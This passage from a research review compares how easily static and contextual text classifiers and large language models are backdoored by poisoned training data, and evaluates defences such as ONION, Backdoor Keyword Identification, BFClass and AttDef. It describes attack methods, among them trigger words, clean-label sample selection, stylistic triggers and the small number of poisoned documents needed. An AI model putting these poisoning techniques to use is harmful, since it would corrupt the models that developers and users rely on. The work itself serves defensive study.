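The ASR also makes attacks on weak classifiers look more effective than they are, because it counts a classifier's ordinary mistakes as successes. The CNN had an ASR of 90.3% and XLNet had one of 95.8%. But when trained without the poisoned texts, the CNN still gave the attacker's label to 35.0% of the texts with a trigger word, compared with 15.4% for XLNet. The backdoor therefore added 55 points to the CNN's ASR and 80 to XLNet's. The CNN was a weak classifier in general, with a clean accuracy of 71% against XLNet's 86%. It was also the only static model of the three, the smallest,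 and the only one without a pretrained network, so any of these could explain the difference.

### A trigger that sounds like praise

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, compared a wider range of models. They wanted classifiers to treat praise for male actors as a bad sign, so they added "He is a powerful actor" to some of the training reviews and labelled these negative. The contextual models were BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but a longer and better-tuned pretraining. The static ones included a small LSTM that learned everything, including its word vectors, from the labelled reviews. They also tested Doc2Vec, an extension of word2vec that gives each document a single vector, with simple classifiers on top. They used IMDB and SST, the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 comes. The ASR (in per cent)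 was as follows:

| Dataset | Model | 1% poison | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Doc2Vec, naive Bayes | 0 | 3 | 21 | 76 | 94 |
| IMDB | Doc2Vec, logistic regression | 0 | 6 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IMDB | BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST | LSTM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SST | BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
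| SST | RoBERTa | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that the most modern models are the most vulnerable, followed by LSTMs and then Doc2Vec. The Doc2Vec result makes sense because the vector has to represent the whole review, so adding five words to a 231-word text changes the vector only a little, much as a trigger loses weight in a fastText average. The classifier on top also can't adjust the vectors to make the trigger stand out.

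The rest of the table should be read with more caution. Nearly all the success rates in the paper are multiples of 1/33 (0.030, 0.061, 0.212 and so on), which suggests that they come from about 33 test texts. The rates for a further test on paraphrased texts are multiples of 1/165, which fits five paraphrases of each of the 33. With so few texts, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Sampling error of that size is far too small to explain jumps from 0% to 100%, but it isn't the only source of chance. BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same design, yet they were 100 points apart at a poison rate of 1% on IMDB. Since two such similar models can differ this much, a gap between BERT and an LSTM at a single poison rate is weak evidence about embeddings.

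The LSTM's row of zeros on SST is odd. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 79%, so even without a backdoor one would expect it to mistake a few of 33 positive sentences for negative ones. It mistook none, probably because the trigger is a compliment and pushes the label towards "positive". But by the end of the series, about one training text in seven contained the trigger together with a negative label, and the LSTM still had not learned to associate the two.

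This is unlikely to be a general strength of LSTMs. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) trained a very similar LSTM on SST-2 and poisoned only 2% of the texts with a neutral sentence. The ASR was 86.7%, even though the attack was clean-label.

### Poisoned texts with correct labels

In another of their clean-label attacks, Kirci and Gursoy inserted strings such as "cf" into randomly chosen texts that made up 2% of the training data. Besides the LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, they tested DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers. The third dataset, HateSpeech, consists of short comments with the labels "hateful" and "clean". The last four columns give the ASR in per cent:

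| Dataset | Average length (words) | Poisoned texts | LSTM | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 234 | 450 | 41.8 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| SST-2 | 19.3 | 138 | 85.5 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 33.7 |
| HateSpeech | 18.3 | 154 | 92.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 0.0 |

BERT was slightly easier to poison than the LSTM on the short texts, but the LSTM was much easier to poison on IMDB. The three transformers had a clean accuracy of 92% to 94% on IMDB, so an ASR of 6% to 8% is about what their ordinary mistakes would produce, and they had apparently not learned the backdoor at all.

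RoBERTa's 0.0% ASR on HateSpeech probably reflects a failure of training rather than resistance to the backdoor. Its clean accuracy in that run was 86.0%, and the same figure recurs in many of its other runs on this dataset, nearly always with an ASR of zero. A model that gave every comment the more common label would produce this pattern. In a run on SST-2 with a trigger sentence, RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

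The way classifiers learn plausibly explains the LSTM's lead on IMDB. In standard training, an example raises the score of its label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier already gives that label. Suppose a strong classifier gives a negative review a 0.98 probability of being negative, while a weak one gives it 0.80. A clean-label attack keeps the label "negative", so $1 - p$ is 0.02 for the strong classifier and 0.20 for the weak one. The strong classifier therefore learns much less from the poisoned text.

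By the same arithmetic, a strong classifier is slightly easier to poison in a dirty-label attack. If the attacker relabels the review as "positive", the strong classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.02, so the push is 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the weak classifier. Both effects would be larger on IMDB than on SST-2, because a long review contains more evidence for its true label than a single sentence does.

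Kirci and Gursoy used this idea to improve the attack. They trained a BERT model in advance and put the trigger only into the texts of the desired class that this model rated least typical of that class. On IMDB, the ASR rose from 6.5% to 93.9% for BERT and from 7.7% to 90.0% for DistilBERT, but only from 41.8% to 60.5% for the LSTM. Changing the choice of texts therefore reversed the order of the two families, with the same dataset, strings and poison rate. RoBERTa is an exception, since its ASR on IMDB stayed at 5.3%, although the same choice of texts raised it from 5.7% to 90.3% when the trigger was a sentence.

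Training time may also have contributed. The LSTM went through the data up to 20 times and the transformers only twice, so the LSTM may have been trained on each poisoned review ten times as often. Training time alone can't explain the results, because the LSTM had no such lead on the short texts. But the IMDB figures reflect a difference in training schedule as well as in the kind of model.

### Attacks with plenty of poison

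When the attacker changes the labels and poisons a tenth or more of the training data, nearly every classifier learns a trigger word. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, poisoned 10% of three datasets and attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes text in both directions. Besides rare words, they tried a new trigger that replaces a text's punctuation marks with a fixed sequence where it looks most natural. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, poisoned about 15% of five datasets. They had ChatGPT rewrite each poisoned text without changing its sentiment, and used ChatGPT's style as a new trigger.

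The ASR (in per cent) for a selection of these experiments was:

| Study | Trigger | Dataset | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Rare words | AG News | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Rare words | IMDB | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Punctuation | AG News | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Punctuation | IMDB | 95.0 | 99.9 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Rare words | SST-2 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
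| Li, Yang and colleagues | Rare words | IMDB | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | ChatGPT's style | SST-2 | 98.5 | 90.2 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | ChatGPT's style | IMDB | 92.5 | 99.5 |

With rare trigger words, BERT scored higher on every dataset in both studies, but never by more than 1.5 points. RoBERTa scored between 98.0% and 99.9%. Scores this close to the maximum don't show how much less poison would have been enough, so the model families could still differ greatly at low poison rates.

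The models differ a little more on the subtler triggers. The average IMDB review has 53 punctuation marks, and the marks in the trigger are common. Sheng and colleagues suspect that a BiLSTM has trouble picking out the combination when it can appear anywhere in a long text. When they always used the first few punctuation marks of the review instead, the BiLSTM's ASR rose from 95.0% to 99.6%. This fits their explanation and resembles the effect of a fixed position on BERT in the "director" experiment.

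When the trigger was ChatGPT's writing style, BERT had the higher ASR on long reviews, including those from Amazon and Yelp, while the BiLSTM had the higher ASR on SST-2. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that a short text may not contain enough signs of rewriting. This would explain BERT's low ASR on SST-2 but not the BiLSTM's high one. Part of the BiLSTM's ASR may come from ordinary mistakes, since its accuracy on SST-2 without a backdoor was only 77%, compared with BERT's 92%. The BiLSTM also trained for 50 epochs, compared with 13 for BERT.

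In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues also attacked both kinds of model, but using different data. They trained LSTMs on IMDB and Amazon reviews, and BERT-large on SST-5. When the trigger was an invisible character at the end of the text, the ASR was 99.9% and 99.3% for the LSTMs and 100% for BERT. They looked for the lowest workable poison rate only on SST-5, where 2% was enough for an ASR of 100% with a fixed trigger word. The results confirm that both kinds of model are vulnerable but can't show which is easier to poison.

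### Why the comparisons disagree

The trigger word's frequency explains some of the disagreement. Yavuz and Gursoy repeated their attack on IMDB at a poison rate of 5% with other adjectives in place of "powerful", which occurs 980 times in the dataset. For Doc2Vec with logistic regression, the ASR rose from 42% with "powerful" to 91% with "capable" (433 occurrences) and 100% with "vigorous" (18). The LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa reached 100% with all three words. A study that uses only strings like "cf" will therefore find small differences between models, while one that uses everyday words will find larger ones. The limit in *BFClass* also suggests this, since its slope, which measures how much clean occurrences hinder the attack, was smaller for the larger models.

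Longer texts can make BERT easier or harder to poison, depending on the trigger and the labels. When the trigger is ChatGPT's style, a long review contains many traces of it, and a transformer like BERT can use them all at once. When the trigger is a single string and the label is correct, a longer review gives BERT more genuine evidence for that label, so it can classify the review without the string.

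The effect of pretraining is harder to assess because the contextual models in these studies were always pretrained. A pretrained model has already learned much about what normal sentences look like, so an out-of-place word may stand out from the first training step. A network trained from scratch has to learn the ordinary signs of praise and criticism at the same time as the trigger, and with little data it may learn neither well. None of the studies tested a transformer without pretraining, which would have shown how much of BERT's vulnerability comes from its contextual vectors.

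### Poisoned examples and the size of a language model

Research on language models isolates the effect of size better because it can compare small and large models of the same design. Early results suggested that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the attack succeeded more than twice as often on a model with 3 billion parameters as on one with 770 million. Larger models also reached the same error rate after fewer training steps. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found the same tendency on average across several series of models, but probably the reverse within one of them, Google's Gemma-2.

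Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The larger models also trained on more clean text, and the largest got over 20 times as much as the smallest. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

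The same held when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, while the amount of clean data made little difference. If this is also true of classifiers, the poison rate is a poor basis for comparing datasets, because the same rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned texts. In Kirci and Gursoy's experiments, a 2% rate meant 138 poisoned texts on SST-2 and 450 on IMDB.

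It would also change how one should read the limit for BERT. In numbers of texts instead of percentages, with $n_w$ for the number of clean texts that contain the trigger word and $N$ for the size of the training set, the limit is

$$0.092\,n_w + 0.0015\,N$$

The first term grows with the dataset because a larger dataset contains more clean occurrences of the word. The second term implies that a word with no clean occurrences needs 64 poisoned texts in a dataset of 42,500 but only 12 in a dataset of 8,000. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this number should stay roughly constant regardless of dataset size. Li, Mekala and colleagues measured the limit only on IMDB. They then applied it to two datasets of about 8,000 texts but poisoned far more texts than the limit requires, so their experiments do not show whether the number needed grows with the dataset.

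In Souly and colleagues' experiments, larger models were neither easier nor harder to poison with a given number of documents. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that their attack worked more often on larger models. They trained three models on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then fine-tuned them on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for the one with 1.7 billion and 93% for the one with 4 billion. With the other trigger, the figures were 2%, 4% and 11%.

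The two findings may be compatible. Souly and colleagues tested their models directly after the poisoned training, whereas the models in the 2026 experiment went through several rounds of clean training before being tested. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better during such rounds. If so, size would affect how long a backdoor lasts more than how easily a model acquires it.

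Even without a trigger, poisoned data can worsen a language model's predictions on clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this sensitivity to poisoning and found that it also increases with model size.

All of these language models are contextual, so the type of embedding can't explain the differences between them. Size is therefore a serious alternative explanation when BERT is easier to poison than a much smaller static classifier. But even the smallest of the models from 2025 and 2026 has more than five times as many parameters as BERT-base. Among these studies, only *BFClass* measured how the amount of poison needed differs between a TextCNN and BERT.

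## Defences that find and remove the suspicious word

A trigger word can only change the label of a text that contains it, so the obvious defence is to find and remove the word. Training-time defences delete suspicious words from the training set, or discard the texts that contain them, and then train a new model. Test-time defences keep the poisoned model and remove suspicious words from each incoming text before the model classifies it.

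In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) note that training-time defences only help people who have the training data. Someone who has downloaded a finished model needs a test-time defence. Their toolkit, OpenBackdoor, puts 12 attacks and five defences of both kinds into one framework.

### Missed triggers and lost words

A defence of this sort can fail by missing the trigger or by removing a harmless word. A missed trigger keeps the attack success rate (ASR) high but does not affect ordinary texts, which contain no trigger, so only removing harmless words lowers clean accuracy.

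Suppose a test-time defence misses the trigger in a share $m$ of the texts that contain it. Let $A$ be the ASR on those texts, and let $e$ be the share of the remaining texts that get the attacker's label even though the trigger is gone. The ASR after the defence is then

$$m A + (1 - m)\,e$$

Even a perfect defence ($m = 0$) leaves an ASR of $e$, which is high for a weak classifier because it makes many ordinary mistakes.

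For clean texts, let $q$ be the share from which the defence removes at least one word. Let $b$ be the share of those texts whose label changes from right to wrong as a result, and $c$ the share whose label changes from wrong to right. The loss in clean accuracy is

$$q\,(b - c)$$

If the defence chooses words without using the classifier, $q$ depends on the defence and the texts, while $b$ and $c$ also depend on the classifier. A classifier whose predictions often rest on one word should have a high $b$.

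The stripped-down TextCNN from the earlier sections shows both errors. It gives "a moving film cf" a score of −3.0, and deleting "cf" restores the correct score of 1.7. But if the defence also deletes "moving", the score falls to −0.3 and the label is negative again. If the review had also contained "lovely", with a response of 1.5 on the positive filter, the score without "moving" would have been 1.2 and the label would have stayed positive.

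Mistakes in a training-time defence usually do less harm than mistakes at test time. Discarding an innocent review removes one example among thousands, and the classifier can learn much the same thing from the others. A word deleted at test time may be the only evidence in the text for the correct label.

### ONION

The best-known test-time defence is ONION. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that an inserted word usually makes a sentence less fluent. They measure fluency with GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. A text's perplexity is low if the model predicts its words well:

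$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, then deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what is left. The word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the text's perplexity. If a text has a perplexity of 900 with "cf" and 200 without it, "cf" scores 700. A word that fits its sentence scores near zero or below, because deleting it makes the text no more fluent. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Qi and colleagues used clean texts to set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy.

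They tested ONION on a BiLSTM and on BERT. The attacks used rare words, words of medium and high frequency, and a fixed sentence. The averages over these four attacks, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BiLSTM | 87.1 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 98.3 | 46.3 | 90.6 | 88.9 |
| OLID | BiLSTM | 95.8 | 38.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
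| OLID | BERT | 99.7 | 39.3 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| AG News | BiLSTM | 95.9 | 31.1 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
| AG News | BERT | 100.0 | 28.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

The ASR fell on average by 53 points to 40% for the BiLSTM, and by 61 points to 38% for BERT. BERT's drop was larger mostly because the attacks on the BiLSTM were less successful to begin with. The BiLSTM also makes more ordinary mistakes, so less of its remaining ASR is due to the backdoor.

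The clean-accuracy figures are more relevant to the 2023 claim. GPT-2 scores the words without input from the classifier, so the defence removed much the same words from the texts for both the BiLSTM and BERT, though the threshold may have differed slightly because it depends on each model's accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points for the BiLSTM and 1.0 for BERT. If classifiers with static embeddings depended far more on single words, the gap would probably be wider.

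This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the choice of threshold keeps the loss small for any model. ONION also tends to delete the wrong words for such a test. Qi and colleagues found that the innocent words it removes are mostly rare, whereas a sentiment classifier is more likely to rely on a word such as "terrible", which is common and fits its sentence well.

In one of their examples, a review sentence predicts that an actor's "jump from little screen to big" will leave "frowns" on many faces, and the trigger "mn" has been inserted. ONION deletes "mn" and the harmless word "screen" but keeps "frowns", the clearest sign of the reviewer's opinion, and the classifier then labels the sentence correctly.

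### What ONION's errors cost

Qi and colleagues counted ONION's errors for BERT on SST-2 with rare trigger words. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 texts, and the attack succeeded on all 222. In the other 690 texts, the ASR was 18.1%. With $m = 0.243$, the formula above gives the overall ASR of 38.1%. Missed triggers account for nearly two thirds of the attacks that still succeed.

Removing innocent words also helped the attack somewhat. The ASR was 14.9% when ONION removed only the trigger and 33.3% when it also removed four or more innocent words, although there were only 42 texts in the latter group.

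On clean texts, ONION removed 0.63 words on average, and 71% of the texts lost none. By Qi and colleagues' counts, BERT correctly classified 90.3% of the texts that lost no words, but only 81.7% of the 524 that lost at least one. This gap suggests that accuracy is related to the number of lost words, although they conclude that the two seem unrelated. Some of the 524 texts may have been harder to classify from the start, since they contain unusual words.

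The counts also don't match the reported accuracy. They imply an accuracy of 87.8% after the defence, whereas the main results give 89.95%. If the counts are right, the defence lowers accuracy by 3.1 points instead of 0.9.

Later tests with BERT on SST-2 support the higher figure. Besides Cui and colleagues, the researchers behind the 2023 claim and those behind *BFClass* ran ONION for comparison with their own methods, as did Jin, Wang and Shang (2022), in *WeDef*. All the attacks in this table used trigger words:

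| Test | Trigger frequency | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Rare | 100 → 38.1 | 90.9 → 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Low | 99.9 → 28.6 | 91.3 → 88.5 | 2.8 |
| Cui and colleagues | Rare | 100 → 20.5 | 91.2 → 86.7 | 4.5 |
| Li, Mekala and colleagues | Medium | 92.2 → 19.4 | 91.4 → 85.2 | 6.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Medium | 90.6 → 27.7 | 90.7 → 83.6 | 7.1 |

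The same defence on the same model and dataset reduced clean accuracy by between 0.9 and 7.1 points in different tests. The test with the smallest loss also left the highest ASR. This would be expected if the tests used different thresholds, because a lower threshold removes more triggers but also more harmless words. Comparing the clean accuracy of a static and a contextual model therefore means little unless both numbers come from the same study.

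The trade-off becomes severe when the trigger reads naturally. *TrapVLA* (2026) used fluent triggers in instructions for robots. ONION's default threshold caught 2.7% of them, while a lower threshold caught 56.8% but altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. The ASR that remains after ONION also depends on the language model under attack. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), it ranged from 1.6% to 50.2% across models for one attack on one dataset.

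ONION is slow as well, because a text of $n$ words needs $n + 1$ perplexity calculations. In Li, Mekala and colleagues' tests, it processed about two SST-2 sentences a second and one IMDB review every 20 seconds. It would be impractical for developers who choose a static classifier such as fastText for its speed. Researchers still use ONION as a baseline, for example in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

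Qi and colleagues also used ONION as a training-time defence, deleting outlier words from the SST-2 training set before training. This brought out a larger difference between the models:

| Trigger | BiLSTM, ASR before → after (%) | BERT, ASR before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 94.1 → 26.7 | 100 → 13.3 |
| Medium-frequency words | 96.5 → 50.8 | 100 → 19.9 |
| High-frequency words | 58.3 → 46.3 | 93.3 → 16.6 |
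| Fixed sentence | 99.5 → 89.8 | 100 → 97.0 |

With single trigger words, ONION protected BERT much better than the BiLSTM. Ordinary classification errors explain part of this gap, since even an unpoisoned BiLSTM was only 79% accurate on SST-2, but they can hardly explain the BiLSTM's attack success rate of 50.8%. The BiLSTM apparently still learned the backdoor from the triggers that ONION missed, although most direct comparisons suggest that contextual models need less poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Differences in training could also explain the gap.

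### Backdoor Keyword Identification

ONION uses a separate language model to look for odd words. Another approach is to look for words with an unusually strong effect on the classifier itself. Chen and Dai (2020) do this for LSTMs in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, using the state that the network updates at every word. Their defence is meant to stop InSent, an attack they had designed earlier.

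The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and then scores every word of every training text. If $h_i$ is the state after word $w_i$, and $h_l$ is the final state, the score is

$$f(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert_\infty + \lVert h_l - h'_{l,i} \rVert_\infty$$

where $h'_{l,i}$ is the final state when the network processes the text without $w_i$. The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ means the largest change in any single number of the state. The first term measures how much the word changes the state when it arrives, and the second measures how much of its effect is left at the end. The five words with the highest scores become the text's keywords.

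In the second step, the defender collects the keywords from all texts. For each pair of a keyword and a label, the method records how many texts produced it ($N_k$) and the keyword's average score ($\bar f$). It then ranks the pairs by

$$g = \bar f \cdot \log_{10} N_k \cdot \log_{10} \frac{s}{N_k}, \qquad s = (0.1\,n)^2$$

with $n$ for the number of training texts. The two logarithms favour words that are keywords in a moderate number of texts, with a peak at a tenth of the dataset. With 25,000 reviews, a word that is a keyword in only five texts needs an average score 2.6 times as high as one that is a keyword in 500 to reach the same rank. This keeps a few freak scores from winning.

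The last step is to discard every training text that has the highest-ranked word among its keywords and train a new model on the rest. When the trigger was the sentence "time flies like an arrow", the highest-ranked word on IMDB was "flies". That one word was enough to discard 98.4% of the poisoned reviews, and 97.4% of the discarded reviews were poisoned.

Chen and Dai tested the method on a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors, using six trigger sentences on each of four datasets. On IMDB, the average ASR fell from 98.9% to 12.9%. The LSTM's error rate without poison was 13.3%, so the remaining ASR is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. On the other three datasets, which have five to 20 labels, the final ASR was below 12% in every test and below 3% in most. Clean accuracy after retraining was close to that of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

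They also ran the defence on unpoisoned data, where every text it discards is a false positive. On IMDB, it discarded 0.9% of the reviews, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The largest loss was 3.1 points, on a collection of newsgroup posts, where the defence discarded 2.5% of the texts. But the poisoned models' accuracy on that dataset varied by more than three points between runs, so chance may explain much of the loss.

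Adapting the method to BERT is not straightforward, because BERT has no state that passes from word to word. The first term of the score therefore has no direct counterpart. The second term does, since deleting a word and measuring the change in the final vector at the CLS position works in BERT too.

Tests of the method on BERT gave conflicting results. In a comparison by Qi and colleagues on SST-2, it lowered BERT's ASR by only 14 to 26 points, depending on the trigger, and the BiLSTM's by 9 to 19. In the OpenBackdoor benchmark, Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of SST-2 with rare words. The defence reduced BERT's ASR from 100% to 15.8%, close to the 12.3% of a model trained only on the clean texts, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. It hardly worked on the benchmark's other two datasets, leaving an ASR of 100% on a collection of toxic posts and 93.7% on AG News.

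One reason for the failures may be that the method assumes a single trigger and removes only the texts tied to one word. Attacks with rare words often choose triggers from a short list, so the texts with the other triggers remain. This would affect both static and contextual models, and it doesn't explain the good result on SST-2 in the benchmark. OpenBackdoor's experiments used only BERT, so they don't include a comparison with a static model.

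### BFClass

BFClass, a training-time defence by Li, Mekala and colleagues, uses an outside language model to find odd words and then uses the classifier to check them. The language model is ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer that learned to detect which words in a text another model had replaced, a task very similar to finding inserted triggers.

For each training text, BFClass picks the token that ELECTRA rates as most likely to be a replacement. It then counts how often each word was picked in texts with each label, and keeps the word's highest count. A word is a suspected trigger only if this count exceeds the minimum number of poisoned texts that an attack with that word would need, the limit discussed in the previous section. On IMDB, for example, the trigger "young" had a count of 393, above its minimum of 251. "The" had a count of 713, but its minimum was 3,679 because the word is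 so common. The method found all the triggers, with no false alarms.

BFClass then discards every text in which ELECTRA ranked a suspected trigger as the most suspicious word. If a text contains a suspected trigger but ELECTRA ranked another word highest, BFClass runs the poisoned classifier on the text with and without the trigger and discards the text if the prediction changes. With BERT on IMDB, this second check raised the share of poisoned texts found from 87% to 97%, with hardly any additional false alarms.

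After retraining, BERT's ASR fell from 94.9% to 16.2% on IMDB and from 92.2% to 10.6% on SST-2, while clean accuracy rose slightly on both. The researchers then repeated the test on a CNN of Kim's design and on XLNet:

| Training data | CNN, ASR (%) | CNN, clean accuracy (%) | XLNet, ASR (%) | XLNet, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90.32 | 71.34 | 95.79 | 85.63 |
| Cleaned by BFClass | 35.15 | 74.88 | 16.16 | 85.87 |
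| Clean examples only | 35.03 | 73.15 | 15.39 | 85.93 |

BFClass removed the backdoor from both models about as completely as possible. More than a third of the attacks on the CNN still succeed, but a CNN trained only on clean examples has almost the same attack success rate, so practically all of these successes are ordinary classification errors. Neither model lost clean accuracy, and the CNN gained 3.5 points.

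BFClass identified the poisoned texts more accurately with XLNet than with the CNN. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of discarded texts that were poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned texts that were discarded), was 95.56% with XLNet and 77.57% with the CNN. ELECTRA's output doesn't depend on the classifier, and the method found all the triggers in both cases. The difference must therefore come from the check in which the classifier processes a text with and without the trigger.

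Li, Mekala and colleagues don't report the precision and recall behind the CNN's F1 score, but one can estimate the precision. ELECTRA alone found 87% of the poisoned texts on IMDB and on SST-2. If recall was at least that high here, the CNN's precision was between 63% and 70%, so about a third of the discarded texts were innocent. XLNet's F1 score implies a precision of at least 91%. Removing a single word would then have changed the CNN's predictions on innocent texts much more often than XLNet's.

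This fits the idea that static classifiers rely on single words, but doesn't prove it. The results are reported without a dataset name, and on Yelp reviews ELECTRA alone found only 72% of the poisoned texts, which would allow a higher precision for the CNN. The CNN was also a weak classifier, and weak classifiers place many texts near the boundary between labels, where any small change can flip the prediction. The check also removes only trigger words. A poisoned CNN may respond to "young" even where the word occurs naturally, and then the flips would come from the backdoor, not from a general dependence on single words.

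ONION's effect on the CNN is unknown because the figures given for it in the same set of results are probably a copying error. The ASR of 36.30% and clean accuracy of 73.55% are identical to those of another baseline, although the two methods have different figures for XLNet. That baseline inserts every word of the vocabulary into 100 texts, flags the words that nearly always flip the label, and then applies the same check as BFClass. The CNN figures most likely belong to the baseline, which retrains the model. ONION only deletes words from incoming texts, so it could hardly have raised the CNN's accuracy by two points, and it lowered XLNet's by 2.5.

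BFClass did much worse when Li, Wu and colleagues ran it for comparison in 2023, lowering the ASR by only 23 points on average for BERT and 10 for TextCNN. Their attacks put three to five trigger words into each text on every dataset except SST-2. When the check removes one of five triggers, the other four still produce the same prediction, so it finds nothing. On SST-2, where each text had a single rare trigger word, BFClass lowered BERT's ASR by 87 points.

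### Triggers that no single word carries

All three methods look for individual words, so longer triggers can get past them. When Jin and colleagues used fluent sentences as triggers, the ASR for BERT stayed above 83% with ONION and above 99% with BFClass on all three datasets. ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent, and no single word in a fluent sentence does that. Keyword Identification worked better against sentence triggers in Chen and Dai's own tests, because it discards the whole text once it finds one influential word.

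*BITE* (2022) reports that existing defences generally do poorly against stealthy clean-label attacks, and proposes deleting from the training set all words that occur unusually often with one label. This catches more triggers, but words such as "terrible" also occur mostly with one label, so the method risks removing genuine evidence.

Some later defences do not search for words. Cui and colleagues train a model on the suspect data, group the training texts by their vectors in the model's final layer, and keep only the largest group for each label. For triggers based on sentence structure, this reduced BERT's ASR on SST-2 from 86% to 46%, while the ASR with ONION and Keyword Identification was 88% or higher. The method depends on the vectors separating poisoned texts from clean ones, and Cui and colleagues tested it only with pretrained transformers.

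## The TextCNN experiment behind the claim

The 2023 claim comes from work on AttDef (attribution-based defence), which masks the words that contributed most to a classifier's prediction and then runs the classifier again on the masked text. Li, Wu and colleagues designed AttDef for BERT and ran nearly all their experiments on BERT. They cover TextCNN in one paragraph, one table and one plot in the appendix.

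### How AttDef works

AttDef assumes that a trigger strong enough to change a prediction must contribute more to that prediction than any other word in the text. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) later found support for this in poisoned BERT-type models, where the trigger dominated both the attention weights and the attribution scores.

AttDef keeps the poisoned model and cleans each incoming text. ELECTRA, which BFClass also uses, first checks the text for words that look like replacements. If it finds none, the text goes to the classifier unchanged. Otherwise, AttDef treats the whole text as possibly poisoned.

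For those texts, AttDef computes an attribution score for every word by layerwise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of the predicted label and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed on the way forward. In its basic form, the relevance $R_i$ of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

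where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ added to unit $j$ in the next layer. Where the network takes a maximum, the winning input receives all the relevance and the others receive none. Adding up the relevance of all the numbers in a word's vector gives the word's score.

This is easy to do by hand with the stripped-down TextCNN. For "a moving film cf", the negative label has a score of 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. Tracing that score back to the words gives 5.0 for "cf" and −2.0 for "moving". The other two words get nothing, because neither supplied a maximum. For the clean text "a moving film", the positive label has a score of 1.7, to which "moving" contributes 2.0 and "film" −0.3. The highest-scoring word is now "moving", which expresses the reviewer's opinion, and masking it turns the label negative. An attribution score measures how much a word influenced the prediction, and a word that is legitimate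 evidence can score as high as a trigger.

Li and colleagues rescale the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and mask every word above a threshold. In their plots for BERT, the words in clean texts have scores across the whole range, while a trigger lowers the other words' scores. They don't give the formula, but dividing each score by the highest one in the text would produce this pattern. If they did this, any threshold below 1 masks at least one word in every text that ELECTRA flags, poisoned or not.

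They choose the threshold using a small set of clean texts, starting at 0.99 and lowering it until accuracy on those texts has dropped by 2%. A lower threshold catches more triggers but also masks more words that aren't triggers.

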